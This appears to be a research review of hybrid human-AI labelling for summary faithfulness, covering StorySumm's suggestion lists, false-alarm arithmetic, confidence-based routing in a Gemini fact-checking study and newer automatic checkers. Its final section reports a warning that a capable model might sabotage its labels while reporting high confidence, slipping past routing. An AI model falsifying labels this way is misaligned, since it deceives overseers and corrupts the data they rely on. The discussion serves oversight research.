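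Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI isn't enough either. Schroeder and colleagues did this in one of their three formats, and labellers still accepted more than 80% of the suggestions by majority vote.

The amount of work each answer required did affect how people responded. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

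StorySumm's sentence-level labellers faced a similar imbalance. They had to write an explanation when they marked a sentence inconsistent but not when they marked it consistent, which may be partly why they missed so many errors. The hybrid protocol avoided this by requiring a written response to every suggested error.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system that shows people two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion, on the theory that they can't simply accept or reject one. The best test of that idea so far, Si and colleagues' paired explanations, had mixed results.

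The labeller's attitude to AI also matters. About 1,200 of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. In the hybrid protocol, however, scepticism would mean dismissing more of the errors that GPT-4 lists, so sceptical labellers might raise fewer false alarms but let more unfaithful summaries through.

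## Combining model and human judgements

Researchers use the word "hybrid" for two ways of dividing the work between models and people. In StorySumm's hybrid protocol, a model suggests possible errors in every summary and people judge each one. In confidence-based routing, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, a model labels the items on which its confidence is high and people label the rest.

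People given a list of suggested errors must look at every summary and may accept errors that aren't real. Routing saves most of their time, but nobody checks the items that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### How long should the list be?

Suppose a summary is faithful and a labeller accepts each false suggestion with probability a, independently of the others. The labeller has to reject all k suggestions to pass the summary, so the chance of a false alarm is

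1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a = 0.1 and k = 4, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

A longer list is also more likely to include the real error when there is one. The table uses invented figures in which each suggestion has a 30% chance of naming the summary's one real error, and the labeller accepts that error 80% of the time when it is on the list and never finds it otherwise.

| Suggestions | Real error is on the list | Labeller accepts the real error | Labeller fails a faithful summary | Balanced accuracy |
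|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 10% | 57% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 19% | 61% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% | 34% | 63% |
| 8 | 94% | 75% | 57% | 59% |

Going from four suggestions to eight raises the catch rate by 14 points and the false-alarm rate by 23. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing errors might still choose eight.

StorySumm's hybrid labellers wrongly flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries. The list of suggestions that Subbiah and colleagues print in full, about Hope and the curse, has three items. If that length was typical, the formula implies that the labellers as a group accepted about 16% of false suggestions. If lists typically had six items, the figure would be about 9%. The labellers could therefore have been fairly careful and still produced that many false alarms.

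Real labellers' decisions won't be exactly independent from one suggestion to the next. If half of the labellers never accept a false suggestion and the other half accept 20%, the average is still 10%, but the false-alarm rate with four suggestions falls to 30%. But someone who has just rejected three suggestions may expect the fourth to be right, which would raise the rate to at most ka, or 40% here.

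Having labellers vote on each suggestion, rather than on the whole summary, could help a lot. If three independent labellers with a = 0.1 each judge a faithful summary with four suggestions, a majority will fail it 27% of the time. If the summary fails only when at least two of them accept the same suggestion, the rate drops to 11%. Few real errors would be lost. If each labeller accepts a real error 80% of the time, at least two of the three will accept it 90% of the time. StorySumm's labellers responded to every suggestion, so this rule could be tested on the existing responses. It would help less with a suggestion like the one about Hope, which a line of the story seems to support and which may mislead several labellers.

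The formula also applies to unfaithful summaries. If the list misses the real error but the labeller accepts a false suggestion, the summary still counts as caught. Of the 50 unfaithful summaries that the hybrid labellers caught, 44 had already been flagged by another group, but the score doesn't depend on whether the hybrid labellers found the same error. Their catch rate may therefore overstate how many real errors they found.

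### Reviewing the accepted errors

In StorySumm's review step, the researchers checked the accepted errors against the stories. They confirmed an error in only six of the 21 summaries that the hybrid labellers alone had flagged.

A perfect review would remove all 15 false alarms but would not catch the ten missed unfaithful summaries. Balanced accuracy on the whole dataset would rise from 70.8% to (50/60 + 36/36) / 2, or 91.7%. This is an upper limit, because the reviewer would also reject false suggestions that labellers had accepted for unfaithful summaries, and some of those summaries would then be labelled faithful.

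Review takes a lot of skilled time. The three experts took about ten hours to label the 96 summaries and settle their disagreements, or about six minutes per summary. A team that used only the hybrid protocol would have to review all 65 summaries its labellers flagged, which would take almost seven hours at that pace. Checking a named error should be quicker than labelling from scratch, but the reviewer must know the story well enough to find the line that supports the summary, such as Hope's remark that Margaret cursed her too. A reviewer that careful could label the whole dataset in not much more time.

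Review takes less work if fewer of the suggestions are false. When Zhang and colleagues sent a reviewer only the sentences that all five of their models had rejected, the reviewer confirmed 73% of them on the three benchmarks with human labels, compared with 29% of the StorySumm summaries (six of 21). The texts and the units differ, so only part of that gap can be due to requiring agreement. Requiring agreement also means that an error never reaches the reviewer if even one model misses it.

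Ding and colleagues had annotators recheck their own labels where models flagged a possible mistake. This can correct missed errors as well as false alarms, because the models can also flag unfaithful sentences that a person marked as faithful.

### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues tested routing on a different task, checking facts on the web. Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that certain nutrients fertilise algae. There was no source document, so people and the model had to look for evidence themselves. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

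The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Select relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim, and rate the claim.
5. Rate the sentence as accurate only if every claim is accurate.

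The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The most common rating became the model's label, and the share of runs that gave it became the model's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, the label is "accurate" and the confidence is 61%. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning the model was right more often when its confidence was higher.

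Next, 475 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, rated the sentences without help. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. The researchers then kept the model's label when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
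| People's majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Routing, people unaided | 89.3% |
| Routing, people shown the model's evidence | 91.3% |

(An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, which is still below the model.)

The gain from routing is easy to calculate:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − model's accuracy on them)

On the 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's labels for these sentences therefore raises accuracy across all 1,918 by 280/1,918 × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. People were worse than the model overall, but they improved the labels because they saw only the sentences on which they were better.

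Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences they were sent, overall accuracy would have been only about 93%, because about 125 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were among the 1,638 sentences that routing never sent to anyone. Checking a random sample of those sentences would show how common such mistakes are, but the checkers would have to be better than the Prolific group, who were less accurate than the model on items where it was confident.

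Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the measured accuracy may be slightly too high. But routing beat the model at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Ten ways of showing the model's work

The researchers then asked whether the model could help people on the items where it was least reliable. They divided participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences and scores each person's ratings separately, without majority voting.

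| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
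| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |
| Two further versions without a verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

"Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group with no help. The figure of 45% is calculated from the others in its row. (One caption gives 69.3% for people with no help, but 67.3% fits the split by whether the model was right.)

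The selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence, produced the only significant improvement in overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the model's verdict was right and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. The model can collect useful quotations but draw the wrong conclusion from them, so a person who sees only the quotations may still reach the right one.

When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences the model got right and fell to about 45% on those it got wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the model was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. The same display could work well for items on which the model is nearly always right, but routing sends people the items on which it is less reliable.

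In the debate condition, people saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They did no better than people with no help, whether the model's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the display, twice as long as any other, was too long and that people may have ignored it. They also had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and neither side could reply to the other.

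The case for showing evidence alone is weaker than it looks in the table. Its comparison with no help had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons. If none of the displays had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would have a p-value that low 19% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.023)⁹). Evidence alone was significantly better than debate and than a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other formats.

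People also took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it, and longest when they saw only search results. A bonus for accuracy slowed people down too, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall or less likely to follow a wrong verdict.

### When the labellers have had practice

The 91.3% figure comes from a further experiment in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. Each sentence received enough ratings for majority voting, and the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round.

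But the further experiment was open to people who had already taken part, so practice may partly explain why participants did better. A later round with the same pool suggests that practice mattered a lot. In that round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Less able people may also have dropped out.

| What people saw in the later round | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy of routing with majority votes |
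|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | no clear change | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | no clear change | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Seeing evidence no longer helped, and adding the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. Unaided people now judged 74.1% of the sentences correctly, close to the 75.1% for individuals who saw evidence in the experiment that produced the 91.3% figure. Most of the apparent two-point benefit of evidence could therefore come from practice. The benefit of routing held up much better, since routing raised accuracy in both rounds and with every kind of display.

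The labellers had improved, but the model was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so they had less to learn from it. A labelling team that tests a form of help on new labellers should test it again a few months later.

### Would this work for summaries?

Routing should carry over to summaries if the model's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong and people judge those items more accurately than it does. The Google DeepMind study did not test this.

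*Is the Top Still Spinning?* gives some reason to doubt the confidence scores. Subbiah and colleagues asked models three times whether each StorySumm sentence was faithful and tried to use the answers to detect subjective sentences. The answers were a poor guide, with a balanced accuracy of 50.4% for Claude 3.5 and 57.7% for GPT-4. They might be better at predicting plain mistakes, which this test didn't measure.

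Evidence may also help less in summary labelling than in web fact-checking, where a good quotation can save the person a search that might have failed. A summary labeller already has the whole source, and when Krishna and colleagues highlighted the relevant passages for people checking summaries, accuracy didn't improve. A quotation would probably help most with contradictions that depend on one line, such as the single plate, and least with invented details, for which there is no line to quote.

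### Automatic checkers in 2024

How much people can add also depends on how accurate the model is on its own. In 2024, none of the automatic checkers that Subbiah and colleagues tested on StorySumm reached 70% balanced accuracy.

When asked for a direct verdict, Claude-3 labelled 95% of summaries faithful and GPT-4 labelled 71% faithful, compared with only 37.5% in the expanded labels. GPT-4's figure rose to 94% when it was asked to reason first. MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, labelled only 18% faithful, and its balanced accuracy of 46.9% was slightly below chance.

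UniEval, another specialised checker, shows why the dataset needs a separate test set. Against the first reference labels, it scored 68.9% on the validation summaries, which the researchers had used to set its threshold, and 45.4% on the remaining summaries.

The best method on the full dataset used ChatGPT to split each summary into claims and GPT-4 to judge each claim. A summary counted as unfaithful if any of its claims failed. This method, from an earlier project called FABLES, scored 65.3% against the expanded labels. It caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, as many as the sentence-level labellers did, and wrongly flagged 10 of the 36 faithful ones.

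The hybrid labellers scored 70.8% on the same summaries. Each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so even in 2024 it was unclear whether three people using a list from GPT-4 were more accurate than GPT-4 checking claim by claim.

### Newer checkers

Later models have scored higher on similar tests. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports results on FaithBench, a collection of 75 articles with ten summaries each, chosen because earlier checkers often disagreed about them. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, 84.0%. The prompt included human-labelled examples, unlike StorySumm's prompts for direct verdicts, and FaithBench consists mostly of ordinary articles, so the difference between these scores and GPT-4's 57.8% on StorySumm doesn't measure progress between models.

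*LongNovel* (2026) is closer to StorySumm in subject. Its test set has 600 summaries, half of them with errors, of long extracts from Chinese and English novels. The table gives balanced accuracy by extract length in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Checker | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
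| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Majority of the last three | 82.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 82.0% |

The two DeepSeek models judged the same summaries, so the two generations can be compared fairly. The newer model was 16 points better on the longest extracts but only three points better on the shortest. Its main advantage may be that it handles long texts better, which would matter little for a StorySumm story of under 1,000 words.

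In tests at the two longest lengths, voting among the three newer models did not significantly improve on DeepSeek-v4-flash. Additional models don't help much if they make the same mistakes or if one is clearly better than the rest.

The researchers also tried splitting long summaries into small pieces and failing the summary if any piece failed. At 64,000 tokens, this cut DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy from 68% to 51% but raised GPT-5.2's from 81% to 83%. They attribute the difference to errors that accumulate over many small decisions, as the false-alarm formula predicts. With 16 pieces, a model that wrongly rejects 5% of faithful pieces will fail 56% of faithful summaries. Checking claim by claim therefore works only if the checker is very accurate on each claim.

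Two features of the benchmark make its scores hard to compare with StorySumm's. Many of its errors are artificial, added by models that rewrote faithful summaries. Its standard is also looser. Checkers rate consistency from 0 to 5, and a summary that scores 3 counts as faithful even though it may have a small flaw that StorySumm's strict rule would not allow.

On StorySumm, the 2025 follow-up used Claude 3.5, now an old model, to rewrite doubtful sentences and reached about 68% at detecting unfaithful ones. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a good model can now judge summaries at roughly 75–85% balanced accuracy on hard tests. Current models may well do better, since even GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are several releases behind the best models in use at the end of 2026. StorySumm's unaided binary labellers scored 74.0% on 33 summaries, so we can no longer safely assume that a paid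 labeller is more accurate than the model.

### What is left for people to do

People seem least useful when searching long texts unaided. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), a model wrote 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions, and an automatic checker and human experts tried to find them. The checker's F1 score was 0.678 and the experts' was 0.281. Models may find it easier to spot errors that another model planted, and the task did not involve summaries. But the gap is large, and anyone would find it hard to remember every detail of a long story.

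People judge summaries better when they know which details to check. Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries in *LongNovel* by comparing each faulty summary with a sound version and the source text. Their agreement on whether a summary contained errors was 0.902. Comparing the two versions showed them which details were in dispute, so they had far less to search for.

Human labellers may also be good at rejecting a model's false alarms. Models in the same study sometimes reported an error and proposed a correction identical to the original sentence. They also treated paraphrases and omitted details as errors, or failed to recognise that a general description fitted a series of specific actions. A labeller can reject an identical correction immediately and can often reject the others after reading a short passage, but false alarms like the one about Hope take more work.

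Some questions about faithfulness depend on human preferences rather than on facts that a better model could find. For example, whether a summary may call strange figures "aliens" depends on how much inference its readers want to allow. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about these preferences. A team could have people set the rule for such inferences, then have a model apply it to thousands of summaries.

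Jain and colleagues also warn that a capable model might sabotage its labels. Routing offers little protection against this, because the model can report high confidence in a label it has falsified. Independent human labels on a random sample would offer some protection if the labellers can recognise the errors without the model's help.

They expect such labels to become harder to collect as models improve. The faulty summaries in *LongNovel* already depended on models at every stage. Models produced some of them by rewriting sound summaries. For others, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave scores and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision, and people then checked a sample. If the checkers being tested miss the same errors as those models, their scores will be too high, and only a careful reader of the novel could detect this.
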